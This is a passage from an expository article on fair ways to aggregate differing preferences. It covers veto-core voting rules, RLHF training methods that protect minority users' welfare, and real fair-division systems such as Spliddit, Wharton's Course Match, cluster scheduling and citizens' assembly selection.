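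The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulation with five warehouses, each in a normal state, at risk, or in the middle of an incident. The system can monitor at most one warehouse at a time, and the others tend to get worse. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people care about random sets of warehouses. They compared people's normalized satisfaction and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 under perfect equality.

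| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The Borda count here picks the policy with the highest average quantile. It did nearly as well as max-quantile with five people. With ten people, it produced more inequality than max-quantile but higher Nash welfare.

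The utilitarian rule came close to ignoring one person, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor, and the utilitarian and leximin rules used the resulting numbers without rescaling them. The results therefore show how much damage mismatched scales can do, not how a utilitarian rule would compare if it first put everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale. The averages also come from only ten simulated cases per version.

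The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and estimating the quantiles took 500,000 random policies per case. Alamdari and colleagues say the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. Language models have far more states, so floors for them need other methods.

### Rights for groups

Max-quantile also ignores how many people share a preference. If 99 people want A and one wants B, it chooses each half the time. Leximin would do the same if everyone's utilities ran from 0 to 1. Few people would call this fair, because the lone dissenter gets as much influence as everyone else combined.

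The *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, is the set of options that no group can veto. Roughly, any *x* percent of the people can together veto *x* percent of the options. More exactly, a group *T* out of *n* people can veto an option if all its members prefer every option in some set *S* to it, and *S* contains more than a fraction 1 − |*T*|/*n* of all options.

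The six settings can be combined in 64 ways. Kemi is one of three people, so she can block a combination if she prefers more than two thirds of the 64, or at least 43, to it. She can block any combination that gives her only one setting, because she prefers 57 others, but she can't block one that gives her two, because she prefers only 42. Hugo and Iris together can block a combination if they both prefer at least 22 others. They prefer 22 to any combination that gives them three settings each, so they can block an even split. Fifteen combinations remain, and each gives Hugo and Iris four settings and Kemi two.

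When 99 people want A and one wants B, the only unblocked policy chooses A 99 percent of the time. A person whom nobody agrees with therefore again has only a guarantee that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A minority that makes up 30 percent of the population keeps its 30 percent guarantee however large the population gets, but only if its members agree on which options are better.

With a finite list of options, the core is never empty. For policies, the same holds if groups need slightly more than their exact share to block. To find a member of the core, people take turns striking out their least favorite remaining options, each striking slightly less than 1/*n* of the original total so that something is left. Suppose a group *T* could block a surviving option because all its members prefer every option in some set *S*, which contains more than 1 − |*T*|/*n* of the total. No member of *T*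 would have struck anything in *S*, because the survivor was still available and they liked it less. The options that *T* struck, about |*T*|/*n* of the total, would then all lie outside *S*, which is impossible because the two sets together would exceed the total. Alamdari and colleagues use this procedure for policies, with each person cutting a slice off the polytope.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that the core treats everyone alike, but Moulin's procedure for picking one option from it can give different results depending on the order in which people take turns. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) adds a setting *k* that lets a designer choose between majority power and minority protection. With *k* = 1 the method is the plurality veto core, and with *k* equal to the number of options it is Moulin's veto core.

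Groups can have similar rights over lotteries. A lottery is in the *ex ante core* if no group could make its members better off using only its proportional share of the probability. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this with a toy text generator that chooses one of three tokens, four times in a row. The lottery with the highest Nash welfare stayed in the core however polarized people's preferences were. As polarization grew, groups had much more to gain by breaking away from the text with the highest total utility.

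### Vetoes over endless options

When a language model writes the options, there is no fixed list of them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the veto core to this case. It measures the size of a set of statements by how likely the model is to generate one of them, and it requires a blocking set to be larger than usual by a tolerance ε.

The algorithm generates a batch of statements, picks a person at random, removes the statement she likes least, and repeats this until one is left. The number of statements it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and doesn't depend on the size of the population. The proven requirement is still large, at about 10,800 statements for a tolerance of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence.

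Much smaller batches worked well in experiments. A language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement from each person's point of view, and ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules were given only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. On abortion, the average tolerance needed to prevent any group from blocking the chosen statement was 0.0008 for a veto rule and 0.011 for the Schulze method, a majority-based rule that Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses to choose group statements. It was 0.087 for plurality voting, which was worse than picking a statement at random (0.061). The preferences were simulated, but the standard voting rules came out in the same order on datasets of real votes.

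The result depends on which statements the model tends to produce, because that determines what each group can veto. Chooi and colleagues illustrate this with 99 people who like only the point 0 on a line from 0 to 1, and one person who likes only the point 1. If every point is equally likely, those two points have no weight, and people could veto both, depending on how ties are broken. The researchers suggest giving more weight to options that people value, or generating statements from the viewpoints of randomly chosen members of the population. So whoever chooses the model or writes its prompt affects how well a minority is protected. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) lists computing the entire core for infinitely many options as an open problem, so even with a suitable weighting, a designer can find one acceptable statement but not yet all of them.

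Asking a language model to write the compromise is less reliable than using the veto rule. In the mixed population, a model that saw the 20 statements wrote compromises on abortion that needed a tolerance of only 0.0055. When all the simulated people were conservatives, the model's compromises needed a tolerance of 0.23, which was worse than the 0.18 for a random statement, while the veto rule stayed at 0.0013. When the model was also given a description of the people, its compromises needed 0.11.

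## Training a model with a floor under each person's welfare

A veto rule can pick one statement from a batch, but a developer can't hold a vote on each of the millions of answers a language model gives. The answers each user gets depend on the objective the developer trains the model to maximize, and standard RLHF uses one pooled score for everybody. Researchers have changed this objective in several ways to protect people it serves badly, but most of their methods protect groups rather than individuals.

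### Raising the lowest group's score

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different tastes and fitted the model to everyone's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 percent of that group's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

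Their method learns a separate reward function for each group, and nobody has to say which group she belongs to. The developer picks the number of groups. An algorithm then matches each person with the reward function that best predicts her choices, refits each function to the people matched with it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The developer then trains the model π to achieve

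max over π of [ min over groups *g* of E[*r*_*g*(*x*, *y*)] − β × *D*(π, π₀) ]

Here *r*_*g* is the reward function of group *g*, E is the average over prompts *x* and the model's responses *y*, and *D* measures how far the model has moved from the original model π₀. At each step, the training program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model slightly in that group's favor.

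In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, the algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. GPT-4 judged the MaxMin model's answers against the original model's. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's taste and 60 percent by the second's, versus 55 and 45 percent for ordinary RLHF on data with a ten-to-one imbalance. But the MaxMin model had learned from equal numbers of both groups, and ordinary RLHF on balanced data won 56 and 52 percent. In the other two pairs of groups, MaxMin raised the lower win rate by at most three points over balanced RLHF, which could easily be chance with only 50 test prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that MaxMin-RLHF does much worse when one group supplies far less data than another. The SharedRep method improves the estimates by learning traits the groups share.

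MaxMin-RLHF makes the lowest group score as high as possible, but it doesn't promise any particular level in advance.

### Scores without a common zero

The data also don't fully determine the lowest score. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged.

Suppose one group scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 2. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, the lower of the two groups' average scores is highest when the model gives each answer half the time, so that both groups average 1. Now add 1 to both of the second group's scores. The formula still predicts that this group picks B over A 88 percent of the time, but the model now gives A three quarters of the time, because that makes both groups average 1.5. If we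 add 2 instead, the model always gives A, and the second group never gets the answer it prefers.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward function gives every response a lower score than the others do, it largely decides the result. They replace each score *r*(*x*, *y*) with

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log E[exp(*r*(*x*, *y*′)/β)]

where the average covers the responses *y*′ that the original model would give to the same prompt. Anything added to all of a group's scores raises both terms equally and cancels out, so in the example the model goes back to giving each answer half the time.

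This fixes the zero point of each group's scores but not their unit. Suppose the second group chooses more consistently, so that its scores are 0 and 4. If β is 1 and the original model gives both answers equally often, the new model gives B about 65 percent of the time. A group can therefore gain influence simply by choosing more consistently.

Wang and colleagues also avoid a further round of reinforcement learning. They start with a separate model π_*k* for each reward function and combine the models' probabilities:

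π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₁(*y* | *x*)^*w*₁ × π₂(*y* | *x*)^*w*₂ × …

An algorithm chooses the weights, which add up to 1, to solve the max-min problem with the adjusted scores. Because the combined model multiplies the group models' probabilities, a response that one group's model almost never gives stays rare if that group has substantial weight. The combined model did about as well as MaxMin-RLHF or better, with much less computation.

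*APPA* (2026) uses a different convention, keeping every group's reward between 0 and 1. It is for federated training, where each group's data stay with the group, and it gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that methods that maximize reward always need a convention of this kind, for example subtracting the average score of all responses to a prompt. It proposes a training method that gives the same result however the scores shift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some connections between social choice and methods like MaxMin-RLHF as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

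### A minimum for one group

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, set an explicit minimum for a protected group. If *r*₁ is the reward function of the main users and *r*₂ that of the protected group, the developer maximizes

E[*r*₁] − β × *D*(π, π₀), subject to E[*r*₂] ≥ *J*

The best model gives response *y* with a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp((*r*₁ + λ*r*₂)/β). The multiplier λ is zero if the protected group would reach *J* without it, and otherwise just large enough for the group to reach *J*.

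The zero point matters here too, because adding a constant to *r*₂ can lift the group above *J* without improving any answer. Latham and Moharrami note that a floor on the change from the original model, E[*r*₂] under π minus E[*r*₂] under π₀, doesn't have this problem, because the constant cancels. Either kind of floor applies to an average over the prompts the developer expects. It doesn't guarantee anything about a single prompt or response, and it may fail if users start asking different questions.

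The method extends to several floors, so in principle a developer could set one for each person. But each person would then need her own reward function, and most people supply few comparisons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that with little feedback per user, individual reward models became unstable, and that grouping similar users produced higher welfare. This is a practical reason for setting floors for groups rather than individuals, although it doesn't help someone who differs from the rest of her group.

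### A floor for each person

*Harm-bounded alignment*, a method from Wojtowicz and colleagues, makes personal floors manageable by assuming that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. People then differ only in their weights, which take far less data to estimate than a whole reward model.

Suppose a model chooses between a detailed answer and a brief one for half of its questions, and between a funny answer and a serious one for the other half. The answers in each pair differ by four units of detail or humor and are otherwise alike. Three users weight detail and humor as follows.

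| | Detail | Humor |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 2 |
| Petra | −2 | 1 |

The *impact vector* records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip between the answers would:

ψ = E[*d* × (*p* − ½)]

Here *d* is the difference in features between the first answer and the second, *p* is the probability that the model gives the first, and the average covers all questions. In the example, the impact on detail runs from −1, if the model always gives the brief answer, to 1, if it always gives the detailed one. The impact on humor has the same range.

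If θ_*n* is the list of person *n*'s weights and ψ is the list of impacts on each feature, her welfare compared with a coin flip is the inner product θ_*n* · ψ, the sum of each weight times the impact on that feature. An impact of 1 on both features gives Petra −2 + 1 = −1, so she would be better off with a coin flip.

A floor *b*_*n* for each person is then a linear constraint, and the developer solves

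max over ψ of Σ *w*_*n* (θ_*n* · ψ), subject to θ_*n* · ψ ≥ *b*_*n* for every person *n*

where *w*_*n* is the weight that person *n* has in the total. The impacts that a model can achieve form a polytope, so this is a linear program. With equal weights of 1, the example has these solutions.

| Floor for everyone | Impact on detail | Impact on humor | Lena | Omar | Petra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
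| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 0 | ½ | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last step is to find a model that produces the chosen impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of parameters produces each impact in the interior of the polytope, and that a model can come arbitrarily close to any impact on the boundary. With a floor of zero, the model gives the detailed answer in three quarters of the cases where the possible answers differ in detail. Petra still gets many answers she finds too long, but the humor makes up for them on average. Her floor is therefore an ex ante guarantee, averaged over questions and the model's random choices.

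The solution also maximizes a reweighted total,

Σ (*w*_*n* + λ_*n*) (θ_*n* · ψ)

where the multiplier λ_*n* is zero for anyone above her floor. With a floor of zero, Petra's multiplier is 1, so she counts twice. Her dislike of detail then exactly offsets Lena's and Omar's liking for it (3 + 1 − 4 = 0), which is why a mixture of detailed and brief answers can be optimal. The multiplier is also the price of her protection, since raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.1.

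In the example, 1 is the highest floor that everyone can reach at once, and setting the floor there gives the same result as maximizing the lowest welfare. If the floor is lower, the welfare of people above it still counts toward the total, whereas max-min training ignores their welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under a coin flip, which is always possible because the model can behave like a coin flip. The developer can also promise that nobody does worse than under a random dictatorship, or that nobody loses more than, say, 5 percent of the most they could have gained. These promises don't depend on the unit used to measure a person's utility, but the highest common floor and the total that the developer maximizes do.

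### What one more person can cost

Suppose Rosa joins the three users. She doesn't care about detail and mildly dislikes humor, so her weights are 0 and −1. Without a floor, the model still gives the detailed and the funny answers every time, which leaves Petra and Rosa at −1 each and brings the total to 5. A floor of −½ for everyone reduces the total to 2.5.

With a floor of zero, the total is zero. Rosa's floor rules out any extra humor, and without it the model can't compensate Petra for more detail or Lena for less. Giving less humor than a coin flip wouldn't compensate either of them. The model therefore has to flip a coin on every question, and none of the four gains anything. In general, a floor of zero allows some gain only if some change from the coin flip benefits somebody and harms nobody. The more people disagree, the less likely such a change is to exist.

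Wojtowicz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their test on 2,387 annotators. The data came from Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 choices between language-model responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. Besides RLHF and the model with the highest total, they tested a *strategyproof* model, which gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Like the other two, it left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have.

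Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare. The reduction was due to a small number of people whose welfare was at their floor. If one of them were removed from the dataset, everyone else's welfare would rise.

This gives whoever assembles the population a reason to leave out unusual people, who would then have no floor. The test excluded more than 600 annotators because they had made fewer than 20 choices. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a deployed system the same cutoff would leave anyone who rarely gives feedback without a floor.

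The researchers calculated which of two existing responses each rule would choose, and did not retrain a language model. The guarantee would apply exactly to a retrained model only if the developer froze the model's internal features and trained a final layer on top of them. If training also changed the features, the guarantee would hold only approximately. The guarantee protects each person's fitted preferences, which predicted about three quarters of annotators' choices on comparisons not used in the fitting.

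A developer who finds strict floors too expensive can relax them. One version assumes that people have some *public spirit*, a number γ between 0 and 1, and allows a loss to a person if

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × the average gain

With only Lena, Omar and Petra, the model without a floor lowers Petra's welfare by 1 and raises average welfare by 2, so the rule would allow it at γ = ½. Another version limits how far the model may lower everyone else's average welfare to accommodate any one person. Under that version, accommodating Rosa would reduce the others' welfare much less, but she would also have weaker protection.

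### When the floor covers a group

The same linear program can protect groups if the developer replaces each person's weights with her group's average. Suppose Lena and Petra form a group. Their average weights are 0.5 for detail and 1 for humor, so the model without a floor gives the group an average welfare of 1.5. This meets a group floor of 1, even though Petra's own welfare is −1.

MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness. It forms its groups from people's choices, so it puts an unusual person in the group whose reward function best predicts her choices, even if it predicts them poorly. The model may then score well on that reward function while giving her answers she dislikes. More groups would fit people better but leave less data for each group. Latham and Moharrami's constraint likewise protects a member of the group only as far as she shares the group's reward function.

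A method can also consider people individually without setting a floor under each person's welfare. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a language model to predict each simulated user's preferences, then chooses which predictions to replace with costly human labels. It aims for training data that represent the users accurately, with more weight on those who matter most for the application. Accurate data may well help an unusual person, but they don't guarantee her any level of welfare when the model has to settle a conflict.

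### A share of the answers for each favorite

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group people by their favorite response to each prompt and guarantee each group a share of the model's answers instead of a level of welfare. If *y* is the favorite of a fraction *s* of the population, the model must give *y* with probability at least α × *s*. They call this *population-proportional alignment*.

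A random dictatorship achieves α = 1, but it requires knowing everyone's favorite, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. In a second population, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair of answers, so their comparison data look the same. But B is the favorite of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

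Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. For each answer *y*, they find the rival that does best against it and let *u*(*y*) be the fraction of people who still prefer *y*. Anyone whose favorite is *y* prefers it to every rival, so at most a fraction *u*(*y*) can have it as their favorite. The model then gives *y* with probability

*u*(*y*) / Σ *u*(*y*′)

where the sum covers all the answers. In both populations, every limit is ½, so each answer gets a probability of one third. The people who like B best are half of the first population, so they get two thirds of their proportional share.

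With *M* possible answers, this rule always achieves an α of at least 2/*M*, because the limits for any two answers add up to at most 1. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based only on pooled comparisons can guarantee a higher α. The proportional rule often exceeds this minimum. In the earlier example, where six of ten people rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, standard RLHF picks B. The limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the proportional rule gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, which matches the sizes of the two groups.

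The proportional rule lowers the win rate because the model no longer concentrates on the most popular answers. Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Movies recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen movie 78 percent of the time, but at least one group never got its favorite. Movies recommended by the proportional rule won 60 percent of the time, and every group got at least 49 percent of its share. An extra setting lets a developer choose a balance between the two methods.

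The rule did less well when the researchers trained a language model with it. In a test with ten colors as possible answers, the exact formula would give every group at least a fifth of its share, but the trained model gave the worst-served group only 9 percent. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF, did worse, giving at least one group almost nothing.

This guarantee covers groups of people who share a favorite answer, and it ignores how they rank the other answers. In a population of a million, a person whose favorite nobody else shares can count on getting it at most one time in a million. The rest of the time, the model may give her the answer she likes least.

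### Matching how people disagree

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't sort people into groups at all. They train several reward functions, give each a weight, and try to make the whole set disagree as often as people do. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with about 70 percent of the weight should prefer it too. The set is *pairwise calibrated* to within ε if

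E[(*q* − *p*)²] ≤ ε

where *p* is the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response, *q* is the total weight of the reward functions that prefer it, and the average covers pairs of responses.

Finding a perfect match is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but an approximate match needs only a few reward functions, on the order of 1/ε. The researchers fit the first reward function to the annotators' vote shares and the next to the remaining error, then adjust all the weights and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions often matched the vote shares better than any single function could, and using more than about six brought little improvement.

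However, this promise covers the population's overall pattern of disagreement and doesn't protect any particular person or group. In the example of the two populations with identical comparisons, two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, are perfectly calibrated to the first population. But if a developer trains one model on each function, the models will favor A and C, and neither will favor B, which half the people like best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's preferences between pairs of responses doesn't guarantee a match on their favorites, and that comparing only two responses at a time can't reveal those favorites.

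They also prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people far more often than necessary, without losing much calibration. Removing them is meant to keep extreme views from controlling one of the models. But it may also remove the only reward function that fits someone with harmless but very unusual tastes.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the models. The developer can show each user responses from several models or combine them into a single compromise. The system can instead pick a model at random for each request, so that each user gets a suitable answer only some of the time. Or each user can choose a model, which works well for most people but not for someone whose preferences none of the models represents.

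## Fair-division systems in use

Personal floors for language models exist mainly in experiments, but some fair-division systems have served real people for years. *Fast and Fair* observes that most of the field's algorithms have stayed in research papers and names two notable exceptions: Spliddit, a free website for everyday disputes, and Kajibuntan, which helps couples share household chores. A business school, several cities and many computing clusters also use methods from the field.

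### Spliddit's first method

Spliddit opened in November 2014 with tools for splitting rent, dividing goods and sharing credit for joint work. To divide goods such as an inheritance, each person spread 1,000 points over them, and the program took a set of goods to be worth the sum of the points that person had given them (Goldman and Procaccia, *Spliddit*, 2014).

The program then looked for the strongest fairness guarantee it could meet. It began with *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody values another person's bundle above their own. If no envy-free division existed, it tried to give everyone their proportional share. If that failed too, it calculated each person's maximin share and found the largest fraction of it that everyone could get. Among the divisions that met the guarantee, it chose the one with the highest total points.

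The site included the maximin share because it advertised "provably fair solutions" and needed a guarantee it could always meet. At the time, the largest fraction of that share proven to be always achievable was two thirds, but Goldman and Procaccia expected that real users would always get the full share.

The method could still give people with identical preferences unequal shares. In January 2016, a man who had to divide more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture with his three brothers tried the demo with three people and five goods, assigning 200 points to every good for each person. The program gave one person three goods and the other two one each, and he wrote to ask why.

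*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) explains why the program divided five equal goods among three people as three, one and one. Five goods can't be split equally among three people, so the program fell back on maximin shares. Any division into three bundles leaves at least one bundle with no more than one good, so each person's maximin share is one good, worth 200 points. A division of three, one and one gives everyone at least that much. Every division has the same total of 1,000 points, so the program's last step did not favor the more even split of two, two and one.

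Everyone had received the full benchmark, but the outcome was still plainly unfair. A floor doesn't restrict how the system distributes anything above it.

### The move to Nash welfare

In May 2016 Spliddit switched to maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the values people place on what they receive. In the brothers' test, where three people divide five goods that each of them values at 200 points, this rule selects a split of two, two and one. Its product is 400 × 400 × 200 = 32 million, compared with 600 × 200 × 200 = 24 million for a split of three, one and one.

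The new method also has a different guarantee. It always gives a Pareto optimal division that is *envy-free up to one good*, which means that if Nora prefers Paul's bundle to hers, removing one particular good from his bundle would end her envy. Caragiannis and colleagues thought that users could easily understand this guarantee, and that explaining it was more practical than explaining the algorithm.

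Measured against the maximin share, though, the guarantee became weaker. With *n* people, maximizing Nash welfare guarantees each of them only

2 / (1 + √(4*n* − 3))

of their maximin share, and some cases reach this limit exactly. The fraction is one half for three people and one third for seven, whereas the old method guaranteed two thirds to any number of people.

The lower worst-case guarantee hardly mattered in practice. Among 1,281 real cases from the site, the new method gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95 percent of the time, and nobody got less than three quarters of it. For families and roommates, these data support the designers' choice to accept a lower guarantee in exchange for more sensible results in ordinary cases. They are weaker evidence for large populations. According to *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025), 1,847 of the roughly 3,000 goods cases that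 users had submitted by 2022 had exactly three people and six goods.

Spliddit's new method, which maximizes Nash welfare, isn't always better than the original. *MinCovTarget* (Puccetti, Rüschendorf and Vanduffel, 2023) gives an example with four people and ten goods. The division with the highest Nash welfare has a total of 1,506 points, but one person values her own bundle at 305 and someone else's at 326. An envy-free division exists, with a total of 1,498, and Spliddit's original method would have found it because it checked for envy-freeness first.

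Finding the division with the highest product of people's points is NP-hard. Spliddit's program instead maximizes the sum of the logarithms of those points, which is highest for the same division, and replaces the logarithm's curve with short straight lines. The lines match the curve at every whole number, and points are always whole numbers, so the replacement doesn't change the result. Caragiannis and colleagues used this method to solve cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. When Puccetti and colleagues tried it on 50 simulated cases with 30 people and 300 goods, they got an answer within ten minutes in only seven.

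### Splitting rent

*Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) reports that rent division was the most popular of the five applications on the website Spliddit, with more than 30,000 cases solved.

Each roommate divides the total rent among the rooms according to what she thinks each is worth. Her utility for a room is her value for it minus its price. The program chooses who gets which room and sets the prices so that nobody would rather have another room at its price.

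Because rent division involves money, an envy-free solution always exists, and it guarantees that nobody pays more than they said their room was worth. Each roommate's values for the rooms add up to the total rent, and so do the prices, so their value minus the price averages zero across the rooms. In an envy-free solution, each roommate likes their own room at least as much as any other at these prices, so the value minus the price of their own room can't be below that average.

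Many sets of prices may be envy-free. Suppose the rent is 1,000, and Nora values the large room at 700 and the small one at 300, while Paul values them at 600 and 400. Nora gets the large room, and any price for it between 600 and 700 is envy-free. At 600, she gains 100 and Paul gains nothing. Since April 2015, Spliddit has chosen the envy-free prices that maximize the lowest utility. Here, the large room would cost 650, and both would gain 50. When Procaccia and colleagues asked users about their own rent cases, the users rated these solutions as significantly fairer than arbitrary envy-free ones.

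Spliddit went offline in 2022. Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian later restored it with a better algorithm for dividing chores. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) used Spliddit's data up to June 2025 and notes that no public dataset of fair-division cases exists.

### Course Match at Wharton

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has used a system called Course Match to assign students to courses since fall 2013. It handles about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses each semester. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe its design and first year in *Course Match*.

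Students rate each course from 0 to 100. They can also add or subtract up to 200 points for a pair of courses, for example if the two are much more useful together or cover the same ground. Valuations can therefore be non-additive, but only for pairs, because the designers decided that adjustments for three or more courses weren't worth the extra complexity. The website shows each student which schedules rank highest under her ratings so that she can correct ratings that don't reflect what she wants, but students still make mistakes.

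Every student then gets a budget of artificial money, and a computer looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. Each student receives the best schedule she can afford. Economists call this outcome an *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Budgets have to differ slightly because, with equal budgets, there may be no prices that roughly match demand to supply. Second-year students get a base budget of 5,000 plus a random amount of at most about 80.

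The near-equal budgets limit envy to one course. If Tom prefers Vera's schedule to his own, he must have been unable to afford it, or he would have bought it. Because their budgets are almost the same, he could normally afford her schedule with one course removed. He bought his own schedule instead, so he must like it at least as much.

In theory, the market also gives each student roughly the maximin share she would have if there were one more student. Budish proved this in 2011, but only for a market where demand for some courses can exceed the number of seats, which a school can't allow.

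Course Match therefore works in three stages. In the first, the computer tries many sets of prices and measures the total mismatch as

α = √(Σ *z*²)

where *z* is the number of seats by which demand for a course misses its capacity. Empty seats in a course with a price of zero don't count. If students take at most *k* courses and there are *M* courses, some set of prices has an α of at most √(*kM*/2). With eight and 300, that allows an error of two seats in every course.

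In the second stage, the computer finds the course with the most students over its limit, raises its price until half of the excess is gone, and repeats this until no course is over its limit. This leaves empty seats in popular courses. In the third stage, students take turns improving their schedules with a budget 10 percent higher than before, which they can spend only on courses with open seats. Second-year students go first, and within each year, students who had the smallest random amounts go first. The designers accepted some inequality to fill the seats, since students who choose early have more courses to pick from.

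For the spring of 2014, the search for prices ran on seven servers for 48 hours. It tried two million sets of prices and solved 4.5 billion small optimization problems, each of which found one student's best schedule at one set of prices.

Wharton previously used an auction in which students bid artificial money for seats. Budish and colleagues compared how the two systems distributed the most expensive courses among second-year students.

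| Second-year students with | Auction, fall 2012 | Course Match, fall 2013 | Auction, spring 2013 | Course Match, spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the top 20 courses | 32% | 13% | 54% | 32% |
| Three or more of the top 20 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None of the top 40 courses | 14% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Three or more of the top 40 | 20% | 2% | 9% | 0% |

They also used the Gini index to measure inequality in the total price of each student's course schedule. Between the two fall semesters, the index fell from 0.36 to 0.22 among second-year students and from 0.54 to 0.32 among all students. Surveys before and after the change showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness.

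These figures are good evidence that expensive courses became more evenly spread, but weaker evidence about how well each student did by her own preferences. A student who prefers unpopular courses may get her ideal schedule at a price of zero and still score low on this measure. The researchers couldn't compare envy directly, because students' bids in the old auction didn't reveal their true preferences. The comparison also involves different students in different years.

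The guarantee is also equal only among students in the same year. Second-year students at Wharton get larger budgets than first-year students because giving them priority is part of the school's culture, so a first-year student can envy a second-year student by much more than one course.

### Sharing a computing cluster

Shared computing clusters can give their users similar guarantees. Many teams use the same cluster to run programs that need different mixtures of processors and memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness*, which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, is a rule for deciding whose program runs next. The cluster scheduler in Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large datasets, includes it as an option.

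Each team states how much of each resource one of its tasks needs. Suppose a cluster has 18 processors and 36 gigabytes of memory. One team's tasks each need one processor and 4 gigabytes, and another's each need two processors and 1 gigabyte. Each task of the first team takes a ninth of the memory and an eighteenth of the processors, so memory is that team's *dominant resource*. The second team's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler repeatedly gives resources for one more task to the team with the smallest share of its dominant resource.

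Here both teams run six tasks, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. If each team had instead received half of everything (nine processors and 18 gigabytes), it could have run only four tasks.

If tasks can be divided finely enough, each of *n* teams can generally run at least as many tasks as it could with 1/*n* of each resource. A full proportional share is possible because processors and memory come in small, interchangeable units and each team's tasks use them in fixed proportions. The guarantee covers only the number of tasks, so it doesn't protect a team that needs one urgent task finished by noon.

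### Equal chances of a seat

Some systems distribute chances instead of goods. One example is the selection of a citizens' assembly, a panel of randomly chosen residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organizers invite people at random, but those who volunteer rarely resemble the population. Organizers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education.

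Procaccia describes how these quotas conflict with giving each volunteer a fair chance of selection. Suppose 90 graduates and ten nongraduates volunteer for a panel of 20 that must include five nongraduates. Each nongraduate can have a 50 percent chance of selection, but each graduate can have only 15/90, or about 17 percent. With several overlapping quotas, it is hard to tell which chances are possible.

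An older method filled the seats one at a time, each time drawing someone from the group that most needed more members. It met the quotas but did not control each volunteer's probability of selection. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published a replacement in *Nature* in 2021. Volunteers report only the characteristics that the quotas use, and the method assumes they all want a seat. It treats each volunteer's selection probability as her utility and uses leximin to choose a lottery over panels that meet the quotas.

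Researchers compared leximin with an older method of selecting assembly members, using data from ten assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 percent. Under the older method, at least one volunteer had a chance below 0.1 percent, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. By then, organizers had used leximin for more than 40 assemblies. In *Panelot is online*, Procaccia (2021) announced a free website that runs the selection for any organization.

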